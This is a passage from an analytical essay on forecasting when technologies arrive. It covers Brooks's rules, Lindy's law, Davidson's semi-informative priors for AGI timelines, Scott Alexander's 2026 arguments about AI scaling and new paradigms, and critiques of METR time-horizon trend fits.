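Rodney Brooks bases his forecasts on how developed a technology is, and gives little weight to how long people have been waiting for it. In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, November 2018), he says that anything nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory is a long way off, even if the physics suggests it will work, and that something that exists only as a prototype is still distant. A technology may arrive fairly soon if people already use versions of it on a large scale and it needs only gradual improvement, though it can still fail if nobody wants it.

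On this basis he called electric cars and reusable rockets fairly easy, since engineers had been building cars for over a century and landing rockets vertically since the 1960s. He called fusion power, flying cars, self-driving cars and the Hyperloop very hard. The Hyperloop is a plan to send passengers through a nearly airless tube at close to the speed of sound.

Brooks's forecast for fusion is consistent with Lindy's law, but his forecast for the Hyperloop is not. Elon Musk published the Hyperloop plan in 2013, five years before Brooks wrote, so Lindy's law would have given it an even chance of arriving by 2023. Brooks thought it was a long way off because it had many untested parts. He has since reported that every company formed to build one has closed. This is a single case that Brooks chose himself, but it shows the weakness of using age alone to predict when a new and difficult idea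 will arrive.

The figures from Gross and colleagues support his ranking of prototypes and products. Comparing each of the 13 technologies at the prototype stage with each of the 13 at first sale gives 169 pairs, and in 152 of them the technology already on sale had less time left before wide use. The main exception is the car, which needed another 46 years after the Model T. Products were bound to have some advantage, because every technology has less time left at first sale than it had as a prototype, but the result suggests that differences between technologies seldom outweigh that advantage.

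His claim that prototypes are distant holds up only if the goal is wide use. None of the 13 technologies went from prototype to wide use in less than 20 years, but first sales can come much sooner. The LCD television and the compact fluorescent bulb were both on the market within five years, about as long as it took to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and the trash compactor went on sale the year after its patent.

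None of these studies can test Brooks's claim about technologies that nobody has demonstrated, because they all begin with something that worked. They also leave out failures, so a forecaster who applies the 32-year median to a new prototype is assuming that it will succeed, which was not a safe assumption for the Hyperloop.

The rule is less reliable for predicting how soon easy technologies arrive. Brooks's example is IPv6, a system for giving internet devices more addresses. Engineers had fully defined it by 1996 and planned to complete the switch by 2012. At the end of 2017 it still carried only 2 to 20 per cent of traffic, depending on where people measured it. No scientific problem delayed it, but the old system still worked well enough for most users. Brooks now allows 20 years or more for software to spread, and over 50 years of large-scale use before a technology reshapes the economy.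 The studies in the table don't cover enough years to check the second figure.

The computer scientist Bill Buxton estimates that a breakthrough in computing takes about thirty years to get from first laboratory prototype to general use. Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial* quotes the journalist Tim Lee's examples. The mouse dates from 1963 and became common in the early 1990s, and the network that preceded the internet started in 1969, about thirty years before most Americans went online. In 2013 Lee applied the rule to self-driving cars. Counting from 2005, when a car first drove itself over a long distance, he expected commercial service in the 2020s and wide use in the 2030s.

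The first part of that forecast was right. Brooks describes riding in a driverless taxi in San Francisco. He says the operator, Waymo, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles, still very few compared with the number of cars in the city. But the forecast was right only because of the date Lee counted from. Brooks had already seen a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Counting thirty years from that talk would have put self-driving cars in general use by 2017, yet in 2018 Brooks wrote that Waymo was still at the demonstration stage.

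## Estimating when AGI will arrive from the record of other research goals

Forecasters in 2021 could only count the years since researchers began trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because there was no prototype from which to count the years to wide use. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made the fullest attempt to turn that count into a forecast, using the record of other ambitious research goals. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

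Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI research as a field. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability they should have given, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He offers the answer only as a starting point, to be adjusted for everything the person has missed.

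### Sixty-four failures in a row

The simplest answer comes from the rule of succession, with each year as a draw from Laplace's urn. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The median remaining wait is 65 years, almost exactly the age of the field, as under Lindy's law.

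Davidson rejects this forecast because the same rule would have led a researcher at Dartmouth in 1956 to put the probability of AGI at 50 per cent within a year and 91 per cent within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The early forecasts also depend on how much time each draw stands for, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83 per cent if each draw stands for two years, and 99 per cent if each stands for a month.

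Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance a lot, but they don't fully correct for a starting estimate that was far too high. A forecaster who had started lower would also have ended lower. Under the plain rule, past failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but there was good reason to doubt that it would arrive within a year even before anyone had failed to build it.

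### A lower starting chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption that the chance of success is constant but unknown, and lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that first guess as failures accumulate. The other two inputs are the year when the count starts and what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule is the special case with f = 1/2, v = 1, and each calendar year counted as a trial, starting here in 1956.

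After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v). With one virtual success this becomes

1/(n + 1/f)

so a forecaster who starts at 1/100 is down to 1/164 after 64 failures. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m years, as before, gives the probability of at least one success:

P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years to 2036, f = 1/100 gives 16/179, or 8.9 per cent, and f = 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

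This relates to Lindy's law because the same formula gives a median remaining wait of n + 1/f − 1 years, which is the age of the search plus a constant. The constant is 1 year when f = 1/2 and 299 years when f = 1/300, so with f = 1/300 the median wait after 64 years of failure is 363 years. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 makes the same predictions as someone using Laplace's rule who has seen 298 more failures.

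Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy uses this to criticise Lindy-style reasoning in general. It would be a mistake to guess that a month-old building will stand for just one more month, because most buildings last much longer. The constant matters less as the wait grows, and once the search is much older than 1/f years, the forecasts follow Lindy's law closely. If f was 1/300, AI research was nowhere near that point at 64 years old.

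The choice of v makes little difference within the range he considers reasonable, 0.5 to 1. If f is 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent. Values well outside that range matter more. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 years of failure. The chance falls to 1/200 with v = 1, to 1/110 with v = 10, and to 1/1,100 with v = 0.1. The last drop seems too large, since a century of failure was not very surprising.

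The starting year could matter much more. People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, and counting from 5000 BC gives only about a 0.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 equals 139 to 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3 per cent, not far below the original 4.2 per cent.

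### What other research goals suggest

Almost everything therefore depends on f. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic), and at least 1/3,000 |
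| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive in ten years | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two assumed in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 resolved per year | about 1/170 |

Davidson gives most weight to the technologies that a field set out to build. The 11 fields listed took a median of 75 years to succeed, which, taken at face value, implies an f of 1/76. But the list, like Potter's list of inventions, leaves out attempts that are still under way or were abandoned. Davidson allows for this with a cautious figure of 1/300, which gives a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years. The size of the allowance is a guess, because nobody has compiled a list of the failures.

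The class of technologies under way in 2020 serves as a check on the others. If the method gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, it would predict a flood of transformative inventions, which would be hard to believe. (The bound in the table fits its own evidence only if each field has already failed for about a century. Ten new projects with a yearly chance of 1/100 would produce nearly one success in ten years, not half of one.)

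Davidson considers the conjectures the least informative because they resemble AGI the least, although they have the best data. They also don't fit his formula very well, because it lowers the chance of success after every year without success, while the AI Impacts survival curve showed a constant rate. A constant chance of 1/170 a year would give a 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's formula uses 1/170 only for the first year, which gives 6.4 per cent.

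Davidson settles on a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and calls all the arguments for it "fairly weak". He thinks reasonable people could disagree with any of these figures by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method, likewise treats the choice of classes as one of the biggest influences on the result. It mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4 per cent, which is roughly his chance of AGI by 2036 when f is 1/300. A first-year chance of 4 per cent would give about 15 per cent by 2036.

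### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting trials by calendar year gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson's second version therefore counts a trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grow by 1 per cent.

He takes the reasoning from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, the model has

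dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ measures how far past progress speeds up or slows down later research. As long as φ is below 1, the level of technology is proportional to the total research done so far, R, raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1 per cent increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage. With φ = 0.5, for instance, it raises A by about 2 per cent. Davidson assumes that each such step has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

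To connect this with the calendar-year version, he needs to know how fast a typical field grows. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11 per cent a year over two decades. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about 2.5 years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With f = 1/300, the formula gives

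40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8.0%

which is Davidson's result for this version, and nearly twice the 4.2 per cent from calendar years.

This estimate is still much more pessimistic than applying Lindy's law to effort, which gives a 50 per cent chance of success each time total effort doubles. This estimate gives the next doubling after 2020 a chance of about 3.5 per cent, mainly because the starting chance is low.

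The third version counts a trial for each 1 per cent increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson starts the count at the amount of computation a dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for around $4.6 million. Davidson assumes that by 2036 the price will have fallen another hundredfold and the largest training budget will be either $100 million or $100 billion.

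These trials also need a starting chance, which Davidson sets by comparing the value of computation with that of research. OpenAI found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That gain is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation, and the total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With f = 1/300 for calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 per cent on the smaller budget and 13 per cent on the larger.

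He also makes two comparisons with biology. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. If there was an even chance of AGI by the time a training run reached that size, the chance by 2036 is 9 or 16 per cent, depending on the budget. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have done 10⁴¹ operations. If there is an even chance of AGI only by the time a training run reaches that size, the chance by 2036 is higher, at 13 or 22 per cent.

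Oddly, assuming that AGI is much harder to build brings its estimated arrival closer, because the count of failures then starts later. In the evolutionary version, Davidson starts the count only when a training run could have simulated a brain for two weeks. That happened very recently, so there are few failures to learn from. In the version based on a human life, the count starts in 1956, and AGI had about an even chance of arriving by 2020. Because it didn't arrive, this version gives early success a much lower probability.

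### Eight per cent by 2036

Davidson combines all three versions and gives some weight to AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight on any version under which AGI would probably have arrived before 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance, f | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
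| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson also gives most of the weight in the high estimate to a count that starts in 2000, but gives that count no weight in the low estimate. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

When a forecaster gives some weight to AGI being impossible, a higher f can lower the estimated chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster counting calendar years starts with a 20 per cent belief that AGI is impossible. If f is 1/50, that belief rises to 37 per cent by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9 per cent. If f is 1/10, the belief rises to 67 per cent, and the chance by 2036 is 5.9 per cent. This happens because 64 years of failure are stronger evidence of impossibility to someone who expected a quick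 success. Davidson treats such large shifts as a reason to keep f below 1/20.

He concludes that past failure can rule out great confidence that AGI is near, but can't by itself push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the weights. To arrive at 1 per cent, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

### Whether research is a series of trials

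A model that assumes the same chance of success every year doesn't fit a technology that can't be built until its prerequisites exist, such as the aeroplane, which needed a suitable engine. It probably doesn't fit AI either, since nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1957.

Davidson replies in the Open Philanthropy report that a forecaster can start the count later, or split the goal into parts. He models AGI as several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and adjusts the inputs so that the chance of success in the first century stays at 25 per cent. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises slightly, from 4.2 per cent with a single achievement to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because keeping the first-century chance fixed shifts probability from the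 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

This answer is good for someone who knows nothing about how many parts remain, but it fails for anyone who does know. If three independent parts were still missing in 2020, and researchers had been failing at each of them since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 0.8 per cent chance of completing all three by 2036. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20 per cent. Most people who disagree about AGI disagree about what is still missing, which Davidson's method leaves out by design.

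Another objection is that one could apply the method just as well to the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that alchemy would have different inputs, with an earlier start, hardly any current researchers, a lower f and a much higher initial probability that the goal is impossible. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, but there is no comparable evidence that chemicals can turn lead into gold.

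The method works less well for goals that resemble each other. Davidson concedes that his judgements about f might not change if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder. For example, a forecaster in 1956 who used f = 1/300 for a program that could beat the world chess champion would have given it a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue did so. Deep Blue's win doesn't refute the method, since events with a 12 per cent chance sometimes happen. The forecaster might well have chosen a higher f for chess, but it is hard to say how much higher without hindsight.

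### The forecast after 2021

Epoch AI later reviewed forecasts for transformative or general AI and rated Davidson's model the best of those based on the record of other cases. Its median date, after 2100, is much later than the others. Ajeya Cotra's estimate of how much computation would be needed, the best-rated model based on the details of AI development, has a median of 2052. The forecasting group Samotsvety, relying on judgement, put its median at 2043. Some of these forecasts were for AI with a transformative effect on the world, and others were for AI with general abilities. The different definitions could account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for more than half a century.

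Davidson's estimate falls as years pass without AGI. He calculated in the Open Philanthropy report that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with f = 1/300 gives it a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving in the following ten years. The calculation would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020, because the person in isolation doesn't know about ChatGPT or the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved.

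Some inputs have moved in the other direction. In his cautious case, Davidson assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The versions that count trials by computation would therefore have to include more trials in fewer years.

Davidson says that this method is less useful when people can measure progress towards the goal or recognise its precursors. In 2021 he thought the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI that they should make a forecaster more doubtful that it would arrive in the next few years. Someone in 2026 might weigh the evidence differently. Quoting his 8 per cent as a complete forecast now would ignore the information he asked readers to add.

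### If the computing power already exists

Potter's feasibility gaps give another way to estimate AGI's arrival from past inventions. Three quarters of the post-1900 inventions he studied arrived within ten years of becoming straightforward to build, and all of them arrived within fifty. If AGI is already straightforward to build in that sense, it should arrive fairly soon, however long people have been trying.

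The difficulty is determining when AGI becomes feasible. Figures that Davidson collected for Open Philanthropy allow a rough calculation of when there was, or will be, enough computing power, under three assumptions about how much AGI needs.

| If AGI needs | Enough computing power from | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer about as powerful as a brain | about 2000 | 2050 |
| Training equal to thirty years of a brain's activity | about 2020 | 2070 |
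| Training equal to the whole of evolution | about 2125 | 2175 |

Davidson estimates that such a computer became affordable in 2000. For the next row, 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $15 million at the price per operation of GPT-3's training. For the last row, even $100 billion in 2020 would have bought only about one part in 10¹³ of the operations needed. If the price falls a hundredfold every 16 years, as Davidson assumes up to 2036, closing that gap would take about 105 years.

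If AGI became feasible in 2000, it has already taken longer to arrive than three quarters of Potter's post-1900 inventions did. If it won't become feasible until 2125, that wait hasn't begun. Better algorithms could make the later dates much earlier, which is another reason to treat all of these dates as uncertain.

Computing power is also only one requirement. On ImageNet, the methods of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than those of 2012 to reach the same standard. On Davidson's figures, the price of computation fell tenfold about every six years on average, so a 44-fold saving equals nearly ten years of falling prices. This suggests that a team with the 2019 methods could have matched the 2012 result on the same budget in about 2003.

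By that reckoning, computing power was not the last obstacle to labelling photographs by machine. The team would also have needed labelled photographs, and ImageNet's creators didn't release their collection until 2009, after paying people to label millions of pictures from the internet. The feasibility date is around 2003 if a huge labelled collection counts as the one simple precursor that Potter allows, and several years later otherwise.

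We can debate when photography became feasible because we know which methods worked and what they needed. Nobody yet knows whether AGI needs an undiscovered principle or only a better arrangement of known methods. If it needs a new principle, it isn't feasible yet, however many computers there are. If it needs only known methods, it may have been feasible for years. Claude dated the 166 inventions after they had been built, but for a technology that hasn't been built, we don't yet know everything it requires.

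A forecaster can still combine Potter's record with a guess about feasibility. If the probability that AGI has just become straightforward is q, and AGI resembles the inventions on Potter's post-1900 list, then the chance that it arrives within ten years is at least three quarters of q. That is at least 15 per cent if q is 20 per cent, and at least 60 per cent if q is 80 per cent. Both figures are well above Davidson's 8 per cent for the 16 years from 2020, but they depend heavily on q, and the record of past inventions provides no estimate of q.

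## Lindy's law applied to the current run of AI progress

In two essays published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander made forecasts that don't depend on when AGI becomes feasible. He based them only on how long the current run of rapid AI progress has lasted and how long the wait has been for another idea as important as those behind today's systems. He wrote one essay for people who expect AI progress to flatten out soon, and the other for people who think that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can never become AGI.

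### Seven more years of scaling

Exponential growth often slows and levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The total number of cases in an epidemic does this once most people have caught the disease. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off too, but he complains that forecasters tend to expect this at the moment they happen to be looking. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would steady, and the rates kept falling. Forecasters of solar power kept predicting that yearly installations would level off, and they kept growing. (Alexander attributes the solar forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report.)

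He chose these cases because the trends lasted longer than forecasters expected, so they can't show how often that happens. His own graph of airspeed records shows a trend that stopped. The first official record dates from 1906 and the fastest for a jet aircraft from 1976. In 1976, Lindy's law would have given the records an even chance of rising until 2046, but nobody has beaten that year's record.

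For Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, the rule would instead have underestimated how long the trend would last. Gordon Moore described the trend in 1965, so in 1972 it was seven years old, as AI scaling was in 2026 by Alexander's count. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in Fortune (2025), says it arguably began to slow a decade ago, around 2015. By that date, it had lasted about 43 more years after 1972. The strict rule would have put the chance of it lasting that long at 14 per cent.

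Alexander would rather predict the end of a trend from its causes. He says AI forecasters know how to build data centres and what they cost. They don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) works at all. He recommends Lindy's law for someone who treats the whole field as a mystery. Scaling began in 2019, so by that law it should continue for seven more years "on average", with a 22 per cent chance of stopping within two.

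The 22 per cent chance of stopping within two years comes from a Pareto curve with α = 1, where it equals 1 − 7/9. On that curve, the median remaining time is seven years and the mean is infinite. If "on average" refers to the mean, α has to be 2, which raises the chance of stopping within two years to about 40 per cent and lowers the median to 2.9 years.

Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. It could mean that the trend has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year. As with a pending technology, any known minimum for that chance then limits the forecast. If the chance is at least 10 per cent a year, because money or electricity could run short, the median forecast can't exceed about seven more years.

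### Waiting for another transformer

In his other essay, Alexander arranges the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Chatbots trained on human feedback followed in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the question is how far back in the tree it has to branch off.

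Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs. Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore considers the wait for an advance as large as the transformer and for one as large as deep learning. The transformer was nine years old, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine years and a 25 per cent chance of arrival within about three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within about five.

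The three and five years also assume α = 1. With α = 2 they fall to 1.4 and 2.5 years.

Alexander remarks that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years. But he is comparing a one-in-four chance with the date those people consider likely, so needing a new paradigm still lowers the odds considerably. A one-in-four chance within five years would still be enough for his main argument, which is against people who think AGI is too remote to worry about.

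The forecast also assumes that one advance is enough. Suppose AGI needs two advances, one after the other, and each has the same unknown chance of arriving in a given year. After nine years without either, the chance of getting both within the next nine years is 25 per cent, and the median wait for both is about 22 years.

Even a single new idea would take time to put to use. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers. If developers could use a new idea immediately, the transformer's age implies a 36 per cent chance of a usable new paradigm within five years. A one-year delay reduces this to 31 per cent, and a five-year delay reduces it to zero.

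### One rule and five starting dates

The table applies the strict rule, with α = 1, to five possible starting dates.

| Count from | What has lasted | Age in 2026 | Even chance of ending by | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 (Dartmouth workshop) | Absence of AGI | 70 | 2096 | 3% | 13% |
| 2010 (deep learning) | Absence of another advance as large | 16 | 2042 | 11% | 38% |
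| 2017 (transformer) | Absence of another advance as large | 9 | 2035 | 18% | 53% |
| 2019 (scaling) | Progress through scaling | 7 | 2033 | 22% | 59% |
| 2024 (reasoning models) | The faster progress since then | 2 | 2028 | 50% | 83% |

Lindy's law suggests a long wait for AGI if it is applied to the 70 years AGI has been missing, but continued rapid improvement in AI if it is applied to the seven years scaling has worked. The conflict is clearest in measurements by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. When METR first published the trend, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In spring 2026, the best system's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Seven more years at that pace would bring it to about 65,000 hours,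 or 33 years of full-time work.

Applying Lindy's law from 1956, however, gives AGI only a 9 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. A forecaster could accept both results only by believing that software able to do a 33-year programming job would probably still fall short of AGI. Lindy's law can't show whether that belief is correct, because it contains no information about how much more progress AGI requires.

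The date chosen for the start of scaling is also arbitrary, as Alexander admits. In a 2022 exchange with Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that for about ten years people had been expecting this kind of progress to break down and that it "just keeps going". If the trend is counted from 2012, it was 14 years old in 2026, and its chance of stopping within two years under Lindy's law was 12.5 per cent instead of 22 per cent.

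Alexander's wording in 2026 implies a later start date for the trend. He says a mysterious trend should continue unchanged for about as long as it has since its last change, and this one changed in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, much shorter than seven months. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. By Alexander's definition, the trend was therefore only two years old in 2026 and had an even chance of changing again by 2028, possibly by accelerating further.

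### Nine years as an upper bound

Alexander expects a new paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the rule "a useful upper bound". He answers the objection that researchers have already found the easiest ideas by arguing that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do some of the research themselves.

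Even if the strict rule is exactly right, the wait has an even chance of exceeding nine years and a one-in-four chance of exceeding 27, so nine years can't be an upper bound in the ordinary sense. Alexander presumably means that the true waits are likely to be shorter than the Lindy curve implies.

His reasoning about effort partly supports this. If effort grows by 11 per cent a year, as Davidson found for AI papers, and counts equally whenever it happens, the total effort since 2017 will double in about 4.6 years. But if harder problems exactly cancel the extra effort, as Alexander says they usually do, the estimate returns to nine years.

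His family tree allows another test. The next table is based on the assumption that advances arrive at a constant rate, calculated from the number in his list.

| Advances counted | Arrivals | 25% chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the transformer, counting from 1967 | 2 in 59 years | 8.5 years | 20 years |
| The transformer alone, counting from 2010 | 1 in 16 years | 4.6 years | 11 years |
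| The transformer, chatbots and step-by-step reasoning, counting from 2010 | 3 in 16 years | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Lindy's law, counting from 2017 | – | 3 years | 9 years |

The Lindy estimate is higher than the constant-rate estimate only if chatbots and step-by-step reasoning count as advances as large as the transformer. But if they do, the last such advance came in 2024, and Lindy's law gives a median wait of two years instead of nine. These rates come from one to three events each, so they don't refute Alexander, but they show that the claim depends on which advances he considers comparable.

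The rule's estimate is also least likely to be an upper bound on the wait for the next advance when the last one was recent. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the rule gave an even chance of another such advance by 2019, and in 2021 it gave an even chance by 2025. By Alexander's account none had appeared by May 2026, so all the median estimates from 2018 to 2021 were too short.

Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander says the big laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. If he is right, few people with large computers have been looking for an alternative since 2017, so nine years without one is little evidence of how hard it is to find.

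Some readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten make a similar argument about continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after release. Developers now freeze a model before releasing it. One reader suspects that they do this mostly for cost and convenience, and that companies would work harder on continual learning if scaling faltered. Others think continual learning needs a different design from the start. The readers disagree about how large the missing advance is, and a forecaster has to know that before choosing a row in either table.

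It may also take years to recognise a new paradigm. Another reader left an AI doctorate in 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad. The next advance as large as the transformer may already have been published without anyone recognising it.

### Known limits and the moment of asking

We can estimate the limits of some causes of AI progress. Training GPT-4 cost more than 20 times as much as training GPT-3 had about three years earlier. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing at that rate, it would reach nearly $3 trillion in 2033, about a tenth of US GDP. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but spending clearly can't grow that fast for as long as the Lindy forecast requires. Progress could continue only if cheaper computing or better methods made up the difference.

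Alexander asks sceptics for their own model, one that includes the growth of data centres and the speed at which algorithms improve, and that explains where existing forecasts went wrong. He says that people who have modelled these things expect scaling to continue at its current pace for another few years. This is a good answer to anyone whose only argument is that all exponentials flatten eventually. But if the models are good enough to cite, AI isn't a complete mystery, and a forecaster should start from them instead of from the age of the trend.

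Marcus objects more fundamentally in Fortune that the "scaling laws" relating a model's size to its performance are observations that might stop holding. He adds that they measure how well a model predicts words, which he distinguishes from deep comprehension. Lindy's law is compatible with the first point, since it gives every trend some chance of stopping. It does not address the second, because a trend in one measure can continue for decades without producing what the forecaster cares about.

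Alexander's geyser example has the same weakness as Gott's argument, because people rarely ask at a random moment. They ask about a technological trend because it has become striking, which usually happens late in its run. Suppose a trend runs for 14 years and the number of people asking about it doubles every year. More than 99 per cent of the questions then come in the second half, when the Lindy estimate of the time remaining is too long.

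The version of the rule based on an unknown yearly chance of stopping doesn't assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment, but it does need a reason to think trends behave this way. A list of technological trends that had lasted seven years, showing how many went on to reach fourteen, would help, but nobody seems to have compiled one. It would have to include the forgotten trends that died out.

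### The Wharton curve

Alexander ranks *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper by three University of Pennsylvania researchers, first among premature predictions that AI progress would flatten. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They found an inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted an exponential curve and said that any inflection point was far in the future.

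The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair because the two fits minimise different errors. They fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. A 10 per cent error is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon but a fifth of a second on a two-second one, so the sigmoid fit depended mostly on the last few models and very little on the early ones.

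They also proposed a reason for progress to slow. In their more detailed model, AI capability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and step-by-step reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid. Growth looks exponential while one technology takes over from another, but this pattern ends when no new technology arrives. They put the inflection point for basic models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

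Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced technologies. Capability grows exponentially at first, and then each technology that levels off reduces the percentage growth rate. The proof doesn't describe 2024, when growth sped up. The model they fitted to the data can allow for a jump, because it includes reasoning only for AI models trained to do it.

This account is close to Alexander's. He too says new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones ran out, and he describes airspeed records as three or four generations of engines. The two accounts differ on how to judge whether the next technology will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field, whereas Alexander answers it with Lindy's law.

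Later models went well above the simple sigmoid. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR had estimated time horizons of one and a half to two hours for o3 and Grok 4, which came out on either side of June 2025, so the ceiling was three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours.

Part of the difference comes from a change in the test. Ge and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks. METR then moved to 228 tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from about 2.3 hours to 3.6. The same adjustment would raise the ceiling to between five and six hours, still only about half of Opus 4.6's result. Even at METR's seven-month doubling rate, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the estimate would have reached only about six and a half hours by February.

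Alexander is a little unfair to treat the curve as a firm prediction, because Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. But they did claim that the inflection point had passed, and that now looks wrong on METR's measure. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, repeats the claim under a more definite title.

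### METR's measurement ceiling

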